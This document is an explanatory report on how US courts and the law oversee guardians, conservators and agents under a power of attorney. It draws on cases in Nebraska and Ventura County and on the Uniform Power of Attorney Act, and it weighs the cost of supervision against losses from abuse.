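A court with this kind of budget cannot look closely at every guardianship. The Minnesota Office of the Legislative Auditor thought it highly unlikely that the state could review each one even once in five years. It recommended starting with the adults at greatest risk of abuse, neglect or unmet needs.

Suppose a court with 1,000 guardianships adopts the three levels of review based on Maricopa County's, and rates 700 cases as low risk, 250 as moderate and 50 as high. Each year it phones half of the low-risk people, visits all of the moderate-risk ones and audits the 50 high-risk cases. If a call takes one hour, a visit four and an audit eight, that comes to 1,750 hours, or roughly one full-time employee. Visiting all 1,000 people every year would take 4,000 hours. (Eight hours is the Minnesota average for an audit. The other times are guesses.)

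The saving depends on putting people in the right group, and obvious warning signs, such as late reports, don't sort them well. In the Minnesota sample, 45% of reports missed even the judges' more generous deadline. If a late report were enough to trigger a yearly visit, and 45% of the 700 low-risk cases therefore moved into the moderate group, the work would rise to about 2,850 hours. Many of the extra visits would presumably go to people whose guardians are merely disorganized.

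Courts can look for warning signs in the content of guardians' reports, but guardians can leave those signs out. If a court flags anyone who sees the person less than once a month, a guardian who visits less often can write "weekly". A former guardian told the Minnesota evaluators "how easily I could manipulate my reporting". Statistical scoring hasn't made this approach work so far, since the indicators developed from Minnesota's conservator audits failed when researchers tried them on new accounts.

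Courts would do better to sort cases by facts that Daniel doesn't control, such as whether Ruth can use a telephone, whether anybody else visits her, whether her guardian is her son or a company with 80 other clients, and how much money she has. Few courts could find these facts in their databases. Among the judges and administrators who responded to Robinson and colleagues, 42% said their court recorded information about the person's assets, 32% the guardian's relationship to the person, 27% any complaints, and 25% the person's residential status. Most courts would have to open every file to do the first sort, as Texas did.

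The Texas Office of Court Administration used its initial reviews to rank counties by the number of cases needing immediate attention, then by the number of other special cases, and then by the percentage out of compliance. Ranking by number favors large counties. A county with 20 urgent cases among 2,000 ranks above one with ten among 50, although a person under guardianship in the second county is 20 times as likely to have a case needing immediate attention. The ranking is reasonable if the aim is to reach as many urgent cases as possible on each trip, but it can leave a small, badly run court near the bottom of the list for years.

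A risk rating also goes out of date. When Daniel is appointed, he lives nearby, has a job and visits his mother, Ruth, every week, so a sensible system would rate him low risk. Six years later, he has lost the job and Ruth no longer recognizes her sister. Unless the court rates the case again, he is still due for a phone call every second year.

A court that sorts its cases by risk should also fully review some of the low-risk ones, chosen at random. If it investigates only the cases it already suspects, it will find problems only there and conclude that the sorting works. A respondent to the 2020 survey said that a court monitor in North Dakota picks cases at random. Minnesota's courts have a federal grant to pilot random audits of guardianships for abuse, neglect and unmet needs. If they audited 200 cases and found serious neglect in ten, the statewide rate would probably be between 3%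 and 9%. GAO looked into guardianship for more than a decade but could not provide such an estimate.

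## What courts do once a warning arrives

An auditor might tell the judge about the $9,000 that Daniel took from Ruth and reported as home repairs. Daniel's accounting might be six weeks late, or Ruth's sister might write to say he won't let her in. The judge can respond with anything from a reminder to a call to the prosecutor. Hurme and Robinson found that courts vary greatly in how they respond to late reports and suspected wrongdoing.

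### From a reminder to a prosecutor

The table lists the usual responses, mildest first. The details differ by state.

| Response | What it needs from the judge |
|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing, since a clerk or a computer can send it |
| Order to explain ("order to show cause") | A signature and a hearing date, and a willingness to punish a guardian who doesn't appear |
| Audit or investigator | An order setting the questions, and money to pay for the work |
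| Frozen accounts | An order to the bank, usually based on evidence that money is at immediate risk, with a hearing soon after |
| Reduced fees | A ruling that the guardian charged too much or didn't do the work |
| Suspension | A finding that waiting is dangerous, and usually a temporary replacement |
| Removal | Notice, a hearing, a finding of good cause, and a lasting replacement |
| Order to repay ("surcharge") | A finding that the guardian breached a duty, and a figure for the loss |
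| Claim on the bond | Usually an order fixing what the guardian owes |
| Referral for prosecution | A letter, after which the prosecutor decides whether to bring charges |

A judge shouldn't always start with a reminder. A reminder may be enough if a guardian is merely late with a report. But if bank records show $9,000 going to a credit card company, a reminder gives the guardian time to write an invoice or take more money. It would be better to freeze the account before asking about the payment.

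But a freeze can hurt Ruth. Her aides cost about $540 a week and may stop coming if nobody pays them. The order should let the bank keep paying the aides' agency, the utilities and the property tax.

Suspending Daniel doesn't require proof that he stole anything, because the judge can reverse the suspension if Daniel later gives a good explanation. Ordering him to repay does require proof, and GAO's cases show that such an order may recover very little unless an insurer or a bond company covers the loss.

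Most of these steps take a judge's time and perhaps some money. Suspending or removing a guardian also requires someone else willing to do the job, and there may be no one.

### The Nebraska guardian who kept her cases

In November 2025, Nebraska authorities arrested a professional guardian who had clients in 18 counties. Prosecutors charged her with three felonies, including abuse of a vulnerable adult. They alleged that she had used the account of a man in her care to spend more than $21,000 in local shops.

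More than a month later, she was still the guardian of at least 25 people, according to Flatwater Free Press' *Woman charged with theft remained the court-appointed guardian for dozens*, which reviewed filings in 42 of her cases. She could still decide where they lived and what medical care they received, and in most cases she controlled their money. Some judges had quickly suspended or removed her, while others had only ordered reviews of her financial filings.

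Courts had warnings before the arrest. In October 2024, a judge removed her from one man's case after his mother wrote that the guardian had barely communicated with him in four months. In July 2025, judges in three counties removed her within two days of each other for not filing annual financial reports or not attending hearings about them. Yet courts gave her at least 14 new appointments that year.

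Other judges saw problems but left her in place. One audited her annual form, found that she had overpaid herself in fees and mileage, and ordered her to return $473. When a 22-year-old woman wrote to ask for a new guardian because hers never checked on her, another judge took no action to replace the guardian. In a third case, the guardian stayed until mid-December although a financial report was 20 months overdue.

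Any one of these decisions might be defensible, since an overpayment of $473 can be a mistake and a young woman may dislike a good guardian. But each judge was looking mostly at his own file. A judge who knew about the removals in three other counties would have had much less reason to be patient.

State law required credit and criminal history checks, but in October 2025 a Merrick County judge waived them and appointed her guardian of a 46-year-old man. The criminal check would probably have found nothing, since prosecutors didn't charge her until the next month. The credit check might have been more useful, because creditors had sued her and her husband three times in 2024. One suit, for $10,529, came in the month the alleged theft began, though the couple quickly repaid that debt. Neither check would necessarily have shown that other courts had removed her, which was the best evidence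 available.

The 46-year-old's lawyer later alleged in a court filing that she had written herself an $810 check from his account and kept $400 of it on December 5. The courts had received notice of the charges at least three weeks earlier.

Nebraska law doesn't require a judge to remove a guardian who has been charged with a crime, whatever the charge. The state court administrator defended this discretion to Flatwater Free Press, saying that every case is different. He has a point, because a charge isn't proof, and automatic removal could leave someone in a hospital with no one to consent to surgery. But a judge who waits for a verdict may wait a long time. This guardian was convicted almost 11 months after her arrest.

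### Nobody to take over

One lawyer wrote to 11 people to find a new guardian for her client. Getting a replacement appointed took three months, and the new guardian was an old friend of the client's grandfather. The lawyer didn't bother asking the state's Office of Public Guardian, which is supposed to be the guardian of last resort.

The legislature created that office in 2014, after an earlier private guardian with more than 600 cases stole from her clients. State law limits it to an average of 20 cases for each guardian on its staff. Flatwater Free Press' *No capacity* gives the results from the office's annual reports:

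| Year ending October 31 | Nominations | Refused for lack of capacity | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 112 | 76 | 21 |
| 2022 | 94 | 67 | 15 |
| 2023 | 115 | 83 | 14 |
| 2024 | 132 | 101 | 8 |
| 2025 | 124 | 103 | 2 |

The last column makes the office look slightly worse than it is, because most of the people it turns down go on a waiting list for up to 90 days. In 2025 the office took 32 of the 121 cases on that list. Most of the others dropped off the list.

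The office had about 20 guardians in the field, enough for roughly 400 people in a state with more than 10,000 under guardianship or conservatorship. A place usually opens only when somebody dies or regains their rights. Before she retired in 2024, the office's founding director calculated that it would soon need up to 100 guardians and a budget of about $6 million. Its budget last year was $2.9 million. In 2023 the governor vetoed an extra $500,000 for the office, arguing that the judicial branch already had enough money.

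Nearly five months after her arrest, the charged guardian still held six appointments. In three of them, lawyers had asked the Public Guardian to take over, and each time the office replied that it was full.

The shortage is a good reason to hesitate before removing the only person who can approve an operation, but a much weaker reason to leave that person in control of the money. A judge could have restricted the bank accounts on the day the charges arrived and let the banks keep paying for rent and care. That wouldn't have protected all the money, because she was also the Social Security payee for some of her clients, and only the Social Security Administration can change a payee.

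In California, a professional fiduciary kept control of one client's finances for nearly ten months after police arrested her on charges of stealing $2.5 million from clients, according to CalMatters' *‘A false front’*. She gave up control only when she resigned. She later pleaded no contest to taking more than $160,000 from that client and over $1 million from others.

### Nebraska's new safeguards, and the verdict

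Since January 2026, Nebraska's judicial branch has done quarterly reviews of every case held by a guardian with five or more clients, and it reports any warning signs to the judges concerned. This should help judges who each see only one of a guardian's files. If the reviews had existed in July 2025, the guardian's other judges could all have learned of the three removals by the autumn, perhaps before Merrick County appointed her.

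The legislature also voted 49–0 in the spring to send the governor a bill that limits private guardians to 20 cases and requires them to visit each person at least every three months. The bill also guarantees people under guardianship the right to attend their own hearings. A year earlier, lawmakers had replaced state criminal background checks on would-be guardians with national ones.

A limit of 20 cases per guardian reduces the number of people one dishonest guardian can steal from, but it also leaves more people in need of a guardian. This guardian had nominations for 42 people, so at least 22 would have needed someone else, and the Public Guardian was full. The bill's sponsor also worried that paperwork would drive guardians away, since 95% of Nebraska's guardians are unpaid and many are relatives or friends of the person in their care.

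On October 1, 2026, the York County District Court convicted the guardian of one count of felony theft and 22 counts of financial exploitation. Adams (2026), in *Former guardian convicted after stealing $140,000 from 22 victims*, reports that she pleaded no contest, which lets a court convict without an admission of guilt. The case began with one man's account and now has 22 victims. The $810 check, by contrast, is an allegation from a lawyer's filing.

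### The Ventura County judge who approved the payments

In Ventura County, California, a professional conservator often hired her husband as her lawyer and his company to provide home care, and her clients paid for both. These questionable payments were in the court's own records. CalMatters' *She directed $2.7 million from her elderly clients to her husband’s company* (2026) examined six of her cases and found that the couple brought in about $3 million from 2019 to 2025, of which $2.7 million went to the care company.

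She often told the court that her husband owned the company, and the judge approved the payments. But CalMatters found at least two instances in which she did not disclose this, and at least three cases in which the judge criticized her for hiring the company without his prior approval.

In a letter to CalMatters, the conservator wrote that she had fully complied with state laws requiring her to disclose the connection, get the court's approval and make sure the services were in her clients' best interest. She has also said she has no ownership interest in the company.

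California's rules allow a conservator to pay family members for services only when no alternative is reasonably available. If she hires them, she must disclose the relationship and show that the terms are in the client's best interest compared with what independent providers offer. The relative must do the work competently, and the conservator must be able to supervise it.

After the disclosure, the judge still had to compare the company with its competitors, and he seems to have relied on what the couple told him. When one family objected in 2022, he said he recalled that the couple "tend to price themselves at or slightly below the market" and that this was enough for the court.

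Even if that was true, a fair hourly rate doesn't show that the bill was fair. Suppose Daniel's wife owned a care agency that charged $34 an hour when others charged $36. Eight hours of care a day would cost Ruth about $99,000 a year, and 24 hours a day would cost her about $298,000. The rate is below the market in both cases, but Daniel decides how many hours to buy, and his household earns more if he buys more. (The rates are invented.)

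In one case, the company received $873,000, nearly 80% of a woman's assets, between 2020 and 2023. Abusive Discretion, a website that summarized the investigation, reports that in his tentative ruling the judge counted at least $583,000 of this as paid without prior approval and raised the question of reimbursing her. His final order approved the charges and did not mention reimbursement. Nobody outside the courtroom can tell why, because the county had stopped requiring transcripts in probate cases in 2022.

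Families also complained to the Professional Fiduciaries Bureau, the state agency that licenses conservators. Complaints in Minnesota stalled in a backlog, but the bureau left this matter alone because, it told reporters, the court was in a better position to judge. The conservator pointed out that the bureau had renewed her license every year. In July 2026, CalMatters (2026) still found no record of the bureau acting on the complaints against her.

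### A new judge reads the same rule

The presiding judge moved the first judge to family court in the fall of 2025, weeks after reporters sent the court questions. Like the first judge, his successor approved some of the husband's legal fees, in January 2026, but he was skeptical in February. After the investigation appeared in March, he reconsidered the fees on his own motion, saying, "I have an obligation to correct myself."

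Ventura County Superior Court's notes on one conservatorship (2026) set out his reasoning. The conservator had disclosed her marriage, but she had not shown that her husband's terms were better for the client than another lawyer's. She claimed, without offering evidence, that no comparable lawyer was readily available. A state statute also bars a conservator's spouse from collecting legal fees unless the court specifically finds that paying them benefits the client. Nobody had discussed that statute before the January approvals, which amounted to $9,517.50 in a second case, according to the court's notes on that case.

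The judge then ruled that she had violated court rules in three cases by hiring her husband as her attorney, CalMatters (2026) reported. He blocked the husband's fees in those cases and ordered her to stop using him and his company. She replied that she had hired a new lawyer and a new care provider. But she said it was wrong to apply a new view retroactively to arrangements the court had known about and approved, and that she was considering how to dispute the rulings.

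The judge had not decided by then whether the care company must give up any money. He gave the conservator a chance to justify the payments to the company in one case and set a hearing for May. In a fourth case, a family trust, he suspended her as trustee. The beneficiaries allege that she breached her duties by paying the company $1.1 million. In its notes, Ventura County Superior Court calls this a "presumed violation", which means she has to prove the transactions were fair, rather than the family proving they were unfair. She denies any conflict of interest. The court scheduled a hearing for July.

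### Different failures need different repairs

More reporting would probably not have helped much in Ventura County. An auditor could have checked the care payments against the bank statements and found that the money went where the accountings reported. The judge needed someone to argue against the payments, and the court record shows no objection to the conflict of interest from any of the clients' lawyers. A court could require any request to pay a relative to include two independent quotes for both the hours and the rate, or it could send such requests to a second judge.

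In Nebraska, the guardian already faced a criminal case. Those judges would have benefited more from a rule that a charge of stealing from a client suspends a guardian's control over money in every county until a hearing, while the banks keep paying the regular bills. Such a rule would sometimes suspend an innocent guardian, but if the hearing came within two weeks, that seems justified to protect dozens of people who can't easily protect themselves.

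The Ventura judge stopped the arrangement within a few weeks of the newspaper story, so the court had a quick remedy once a judge wanted to use it. The earlier payments are harder to challenge. The judge told the parties he could review only the approvals he had signed himself, which left his predecessor's in place. This conservator can defend the payments by pointing to years of signed orders, a defense that a conservator who hid payments from the court wouldn't have.

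## What checks an agent under an unsupervised power of attorney

The judges in Nebraska and Ventura County had files they could open, but if Daniel acts for Ruth under a power of attorney, no court has a file on him. State law and the document Ruth signed set his duties and determine who can make him prove he has met them.

The Uniform Law Commission (formally the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws) drafted both the uniform guardianship act and a model statute for powers of attorney, the *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006). The model statute covers money and property but not health care. Twenty-six states had adopted it by 2019. Oklahoma's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2021) and the District of Columbia's adoption, described in the National Notary Association's *DC B24-0121*, came later, so the total in 2026 is at least 27 states and the District.

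### What Daniel owes Ruth

The document cannot release Daniel from three duties. He must do what he knows Ruth reasonably expects, or act in her best interest if he doesn't know. He must act in good faith, which the act defines as "honesty in fact". And he must stay within the authority she gave him.

Other duties apply unless Ruth changes them. Daniel must act loyally, avoid conflicts of interest that would impair his judgment, and take as much care as agents ordinarily do in similar circumstances. He must try to preserve her estate plan, if he knows what it is and it still suits her interests. He must also keep a record of every receipt, payment and transaction.

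The older common-law rule required an agent to act solely for the principal's benefit. Under the act, Daniel isn't liable merely because he also gains from something he does carefully and in Ruth's best interest. For example, he can replace the roof of a house he expects to inherit. NCCUSL chose this rule because most agents are relatives who already share property with the principal or hope to inherit it. The rule is realistic, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest son to defend transactions that benefit him.

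Ruth can excuse Daniel in advance from liability for a breach of duty, unless he acts dishonestly, with an improper motive or with reckless indifference to her interests. An exoneration clause might cover a clumsy investment that loses $9,000, but not $9,000 he spent on his own credit card bill. Whitton (2007), in *Durable Powers as an Alternative to Guardianship*, defends these clauses for people with quarrelsome families, who may not find anyone willing to serve without one. As the act's reporter, or principal drafter, she is explaining her own work.

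### Powers that Ruth has to grant by name

Even if Ruth authorizes Daniel to do everything she could do herself, he can't do some of the riskiest things unless the document expressly allows them. These include making gifts, creating or changing a trust, changing who inherits an account, and handing his authority to someone else. On the act's standard form, Ruth has to initial each of these powers below a warning that they could significantly reduce her property.

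Unless Ruth writes otherwise, a power to make gifts is limited to the federal gift tax exclusion, which is $19,000 per recipient in 2026, but the total is not limited. If Daniel gave $19,000 each to himself, his wife and their two children, $76,000 of Ruth's $200,000 would be gone in a year. The gifts would also have to fit her known wishes or, if he knew of none, her best interest. They almost certainly wouldn't, because she needs her savings to pay for home care, but somebody would have to challenge them.

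The act places an extra restriction on agents who aren't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant. A neighbor with a power to make gifts couldn't give Ruth's money to himself or his dependents unless she had specifically allowed it. The restriction doesn't apply to Daniel because he is her son.

Whitton acknowledges that an abusive agent can still take the principal's property even if the document clearly forbids gifts. But an express limit makes the breach easier to prove, and a bank that reads the document can see that Daniel has no authority to change a beneficiary.

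### Who can ask to see the records

Daniel has to keep records, but he doesn't have to send them to anyone until a court orders it or one of a few people asks. He then has 30 days to comply, and another 30 if he explains in writing why he needs them. A larger group can ask a court to review what he has done:

| Person or body | Can demand Daniel's records | Can ask a court to review his conduct |
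|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth's guardian or conservator, if she has one | Yes | Yes |
| Adult protective services | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth's grandchildren | No | Yes |
| Ruth's sister | No | Yes, if she shows enough interest in Ruth's welfare |
| Ruth's caregiver | No | Yes |
| A bank where Daniel presents the power | No | Yes |

In the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws let only a few categories of people demand an agent's records, to protect the principal's financial privacy. To compensate, it let a wider range of people petition a court to review the agent's conduct. It concedes in its official comments that a petition may often be "the only means to detect and stop agent abuse of an incapacitated principal".

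Ruth's sister needs the bank statements to decide whether a lawsuit is worthwhile, but she may have to sue to get them. She could first try adult protective services, which can demand Daniel's records without going to court if it takes the case.

Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act; agent's duty of disclosure* (2026), a bill passed this year, most of the people who could petition a court, including relatives, can also ask the agent directly for disclosure. They must believe in good faith that the principal lacks capacity, and their request can cover up to the past five years. A principal can still waive disclosure, but for powers created from July 1, 2026, she must sign or initial a statement that she understands the waiver and wants it even if it later proves to be against her interests.

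A bank might seem better placed than any relative to watch Daniel, since it sees each payment as he makes it. The act doesn't ask it to. Before drafting began, a national survey drew 371 responses, mostly through lawyers' organizations. Of the respondents, 63% reported occasional difficulty in getting banks and others to accept a power of attorney, and 17% reported frequent difficulty. A power that banks refuse is useless to Ruth. The act therefore gives a bank seven business days to accept a notarized power or ask for further proof, such as a lawyer's opinion. If it refuses without a good reason, a court can order it to accept and to pay the legal fees. (States can choose to apply this rule only to powers on the standard form.)

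In return, the bank doesn't have to investigate Daniel and can rely on the power in good faith unless the employee handling the transaction actually knows about a problem. One reason the bank may refuse the power is a report to adult protective services that the agent may be abusing the principal. If Ruth's sister makes such a report, she should tell the bank.

### When Ruth can no longer check on him

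While Ruth is well, these checks work fairly well. She can read her statements, ask Daniel about the payment to the credit card company, and revoke the power if she dislikes his answer. Once she has severe dementia, she still has the right to demand his records, but she can't understand them and may not remember that she can ask. If she no longer understands what revoking the power means, she can't revoke it either.

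NCCUSL expected a guardian or conservator to take over this monitoring, but Ruth probably signed the power of attorney to avoid ever needing one.

People who could monitor an agent may not know that the power of attorney exists. Pennsylvania Fiduciary Litigation's *Abuse of Power of Attorney* (2009) quotes a Pittsburgh newspaper's report that many abuses never come to light. According to Whitton, some principals don't even tell the agent they have chosen. A power of attorney also doesn't expire with age unless the document sets a date, so Daniel could present one at a bank 15 years after Ruth signed it, when the lawyer who drafted it has retired and her sister has forgotten that it exists.

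The years before Ruth clearly loses capacity may be the most awkward. If her sister petitions for a review, Ruth can ask the judge to dismiss the case, and he must do so unless he finds that she lacks the capacity to revoke Daniel's authority. This rule protects Ruth from a meddling sister while she is competent, but it also gives Daniel a reason to pressure his mother, who depends on him and fears a nursing home, to ask for the dismissal. The judge then has to rule on Ruth's competence, in the proceeding she had hoped to avoid.

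After Ruth dies, the personal representative of her estate can demand Daniel's records. If Daniel is both the representative and the only heir, he would have to demand them from himself.

### Supervision that Ruth can arrange herself

The easiest safeguard is to let Daniel start acting as agent while Ruth can still watch him. Under the act, a power of attorney takes effect immediately unless the principal chooses a later date or event. Some people prefer a "springing" power, which takes effect only when they lose capacity. In the same national survey, 23% of lawyers said their clients preferred springing powers, and 61% said their clients preferred immediate ones.

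A springing power feels safer because Daniel can't touch the money yet. But as Whitton points out, if Ruth doesn't trust him with her accounts while she can supervise him, she shouldn't trust him with them once she can't. If he pays her bills for a year while she reads the statements, she can correct him or choose someone else. (This shows only how he behaves when she is looking.)

Ruth could also name two agents. The American Bar Association's *Financial Powers of Attorney* lists oversight through co-agents as one of four ways the act combats abuse. The act's comments are much less favorable to co-agents. By default, each co-agent can act alone and has no duty to monitor the other, although one who actually knows of a breach must tell the principal or, if she is incapacitated, act to protect her. If Ruth adds her sister as co-agent with Daniel without requiring them to act together, either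 of them could empty the account alone.

A principal who names two agents can require both to sign. Both agents then have to be available, the bank may ask for proof that they agree, and a deadlock could lead to a petition for guardianship. NCCUSL generally recommends naming one agent, with a successor ready to take over.

A professional co-agent, such as a trust company, is less likely to give in to family pressure, and a court would judge its work by professional standards. But at 1% (an invented but plausible rate), it would charge Ruth $2,000 a year on her savings of $200,000, and it might not want such a small account.

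Ruth could also leave Daniel in charge but name someone to receive his accounts. She can give that person the power to demand records, end Daniel's authority or choose his successor. Whitton doubts that many people can use this option, because most struggle to find even one trustworthy agent, and anyone fit to be the monitor would probably be their first choice as agent. That seems right for relatives but less convincing for a paid accountant, whom Ruth might trust to read bank statements but not want as her agent.

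### One clause and its cost

Ruth might add something like this, after a lawyer has adapted it to her state's law:

> By January 31 and July 31 of each year, my agent shall send my accountant and my sister a list of all money he received and spent for me in the previous six months, and of all my remaining assets. His first list shall also show what I owned when he began. He shall arrange for my banks to send statements directly to my accountant. He shall not give away more than $2,000 of my property in any year. If he is 30 days late, or cannot justify a payment, my accountant may end his authority by written notice to him and to my banks. My successor agent shall then take over.

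If the accountant charges $150 an hour and spends three hours checking the opening list and two on each half-yearly review (the rate and hours are invented), the clause costs Ruth $1,050 in the first year and $600 in each later year, or $5,250 over eight years. If Daniel takes $9,000 in April, the accountant should see the payment by August. If that stops him from taking another $9,000 the next year, the clause saves Ruth more than it costs her over the eight years.

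If Daniel is honest, Ruth gets no money back for the fees. But her sister can see where the money went, and Daniel has an answer ready if she accuses him of stealing.

The accountant has to notify the banks when she ends Daniel's authority, since a bank that doesn't know can keep honoring his instructions. A letter to the head office may not be enough, because the test under the act is what the employee handling the transaction knows, so she should ask for a block on the account. If Ruth hasn't named a successor, removing Daniel could leave Ruth with nobody to pay the aides.

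The clause can still fail if, for example, Daniel leaves an account off the first list or the accountant retires. The act also puts duties on agents but not on people who only receive their financial reports, so Ruth should hire the accountant under a written contract and name a replacement.

Few people are likely to think of all this on their own. *Restraining the Unsupervised Fiduciary* attributes part of the popularity of durable powers to their simplicity: people choose an agent, decide when the power should start and print the document. The act's standard form has a few blank lines for special instructions and notes there that the principal may name a co-agent, but it doesn't suggest naming anyone to receive accounts.

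### Should the law require supervision?

The durable power of attorney was meant to be simple. *Acting as Agent Under a Financial Durable Power of Attorney* (Dessin, 1996) traces it to estate-planning lawyers who wanted an alternative to guardianship, including for clients who couldn't afford a trust. According to Whitton, Dessin later proposed much closer supervision. Agents would register with a court, file periodic accounts once the principal lost capacity, and file a final account after the principal's death.

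The argument for mandatory supervision is that a system relying on complaints can't protect someone who is unable to complain. A 2006 article by law professor Nina Kohn proposed "elder empowerment" as a strategy for curbing the "hidden abuses" of durable powers. Nobody knows how common the abuse is. A 2013 white paper from the National Center for State Courts describes the lack of data as an obstacle to preventing it, and routine accounts from agents would provide some data.

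By 2007, a few states had imposed some reporting duties on agents. North Carolina required an agent to register the power when the principal became incapacitated, and to file an inventory and annual accounts with the court. Utah required the agent to tell interested persons that he was acting, and to send them an annual account if they asked in writing. In both states, the principal could waive the accounts in the power of attorney, so the accounting rules would have had very little effect if lawyers routinely included the waiver.

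Boxx (2001), in *The Durable Power of Attorney's Place in the Family of Fiduciary Relationships*, warned that thorough monitoring would "essentially gut the usefulness of the power of attorney". She argued that its cost and intrusiveness would effectively turn the arrangement into a guardianship, and she preferred to clarify the agent's duties.

Whitton adds several objections to Dessin's plan, and the best one concerns timing. If the duty to file accounts begins when the principal loses capacity, somebody has to decide when that happened. Dementia has no clear start date, so that question may well end up in court. Starting the duty when the agent first uses the power would avoid this problem, but it would also cover a healthy woman whose son signs a deed for her while she is traveling.

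She also objects that the court would need a full inventory, which would cost money to prepare and reveal Ruth's finances to strangers. The cost is real, but a conservator's inventory also costs money. Privacy is a weaker objection once Ruth is severely impaired, because secrecy then benefits mainly Daniel, although Ruth may have had her own reasons for keeping her finances from her family.

Her last two objections are practical. A thief could fail to register, and if Ruth had no one close to her, nobody would tell the court. Courts already fail to read many of the accounts they receive from guardians, so they might not read millions more. In an earlier article, Whitton (1995) described durable powers as partly a response to guardianship's failings, including poor supervision, so it would be odd to fix durable powers by adding the part of guardianship that works worst.

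People might also avoid a power of attorney that came with court paperwork. David English and Kimberly Wolff, whom Whitton quotes, predicted that the public would turn to arrangements that may be easier to abuse. For instance, Ruth could put Daniel's name on her bank account as a joint owner. He could then withdraw money without the duties or records that the act requires of an agent.

These objections are strong against court filing but much weaker against private accounts. The standard form could ask each principal to name someone to receive yearly accounts, or to initial a line refusing them. This would cost the courts nothing, and nobody would have to decide when the principal lost capacity. It would do little for a principal who has nobody to name and can't pay an accountant.

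### How a court can step in

If Ruth's sister finds out about the $9,000, she can petition a court to review Daniel's conduct, and the judge can order him to produce his records. If he has breached his duties, he must restore Ruth's property to what it would have been without the breach, including lost interest. He must also repay any of her money that he spent on his own lawyer, so if he spent $4,000 of her savings fighting the case, he owes at least $13,000.

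The act doesn't make Daniel pay the lawyer Ruth's sister hires, though other state law might. The money he repays goes to Ruth, and if he is still her heir, he may get it back when she dies. Ruth's sister could spend thousands of dollars on the case and gain nothing for herself.

Even with a repayment order, Ruth still needs someone else to manage her money. If she hasn't named a successor agent, the sister can ask the court to appoint a conservator, who can then demand Daniel's records and try to recover what he owes.

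Appointing a conservator doesn't automatically end Daniel's authority. Under an earlier uniform act, a conservator could revoke the power of attorney. NCCUSL later gave that decision to the judge, out of respect for the principal's choice and to discourage relatives from seeking a guardianship only to remove an agent. The sister should therefore ask the judge to suspend or end Daniel's authority in the same order, because otherwise both he and the conservator could have access to the account.

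She should also check whom Ruth nominated as conservator in the power of attorney, since people usually nominate their agent. The act's suggested wording requires the judge to appoint the nominee unless he is disqualified or there is good cause to choose someone else. Proof of theft would surely be good cause. If the sister can prove only that Daniel's records are a mess, the judge might make him the conservator. He would then have to file an inventory and annual accountings with the court.

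## Working out when court supervision is worth its cost

If a judge puts Daniel under court supervision, Ruth pays for it every year, whether or not he would ever have stolen from her. Over eight years she could easily spend more on supervision than the $9,000 he took. The cost of supervision is fairly easy to estimate, but nobody has measured how often unsupervised agents steal, or how much less they would steal under court supervision.

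### What each route costs

Filing a guardianship petition is cheap. It costs $199 in Colorado (Colorado Judicial Branch, *Guardianship for Adults Filing Fees*) and $175 in Montcalm County, Michigan (Montcalm County, *Starting an Adult Guardianship Case*). The Michigan court also appoints a guardian ad litem to meet the adult and report to the judge, which costs $175, or $225 if the guardian ad litem has to travel (Montcalm County, *Guardian ad Litem Attorney Fees*).

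The petitioner's lawyer usually costs much more. Law firms publish estimates to attract clients, so their figures may be low. In *How Much Does It Cost to Get a Texas Guardianship of a Parent?*, Law Office of Bryan Fagan estimates that an uncontested case costs $1,000 to $1,500 and that a contested one can exceed $10,000. O'Flaherty Law's *Wisconsin Guardianship Fee Calculator* estimates 10 to 15 hours of a lawyer's time for a basic uncontested case, or $2,500 to $3,750 at a hypothetical $250 an hour. The same firm expects a capacity evaluation to cost $200 to $800.

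Once Daniel is conservator, the court has to pay people to check his accounts. Minnesota's 17 central staff check about 6,600 accounts a year, or roughly 390 per person. If we guess that an employee costs the state $95,000 a year, each account costs about $245 to check. That average covers both full audits and quick comparisons with bank statements.

The table combines these figures for Ruth. It mixes prices from several states, and the lawyers' rates, the accountant's bill and the bond premium (0.5% of a $230,000 bond) are invented.

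| | Daniel as conservator | Daniel as POA agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $3,000 | $500 |
| Filing fee | $199 | none |
| Capacity evaluation | $500 | none |
| Guardian ad litem | $225 | none |
| **Total to set up** | **$3,924** | **$500** |
| Bond premium, per year | $1,150 | none |
| Preparing the accounting, per year | $600 | none |
| Court's checking, per year | $250 | none |
| **Total per year** | **$2,000** | **none** |

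Ruth may not have to pay all of this herself, because taxpayers often pay for the court's checking. Visits would cost extra. In England and Wales, the Office of the Public Guardian's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) shows £2.4 million spent on visitors and 10,647 visits commissioned, or about £230 a visit.

Daniel's pay belongs in the comparison only if it differs between the two routes. If he would serve as an agent without pay but Ruth would otherwise need a professional guardian, the professional's fee could easily be the largest cost. But she would be paying for the professional's work as well as for supervision.

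Going to court also takes time. In Montcalm County, the hearing is typically at least two to three weeks after filing, while the uniform power of attorney act gives a bank seven business days to respond to a notarized power. That delay matters if Ruth's electricity is about to be cut off. The county offers temporary guardianship for an extra $20. Finally, a guardianship takes away some of Ruth's legal rights, and we can't sensibly put a dollar figure on that.

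### Monitoring, bonding and remaining loss

In 1976, the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling published *Theory of the Firm*, about managers who run companies that other people partly own. They called the cost of having someone act for you "agency cost" and divided it into three parts. Monitoring is what the principal spends on watching the agent. Bonding is what the agent spends to guarantee that he will behave, or to pay compensation if he doesn't. The third part is the loss that remains despite monitoring and bonding, which includes losses from honest bad decisions as well as theft. If Daniel leaves Ruth's savings in an account that pays no interest because he is busy, the lost interest is part of this third cost.

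In Ruth's case, the court's checking counts as monitoring, and the surety bond and accountings count as bonding. More of either should reduce the remaining loss, but the sensible goal is to minimize the total of all three. Spending $5,000 a year to prevent $800 of theft would raise that total.

In Jensen and Meckling's model, a founder who sells shares pays for his own expected misconduct, because investors who think he will waste money offer less for the shares. He therefore has a reason to hire auditors. Ruth's guardian, Daniel, has no such reason, because Ruth pays for the bond and the accountant and bears the loss if he steals. She can no longer decide how much checking to buy, and the judge decides for her without spending his own money.

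### Why the rates of abuse can't be compared

No figures exist for how many guardians and how many POA agents there are in the United States, or for how many in each group steal. Researchers therefore can't measure the benefit of supervision by comparing the two groups' rates of theft.

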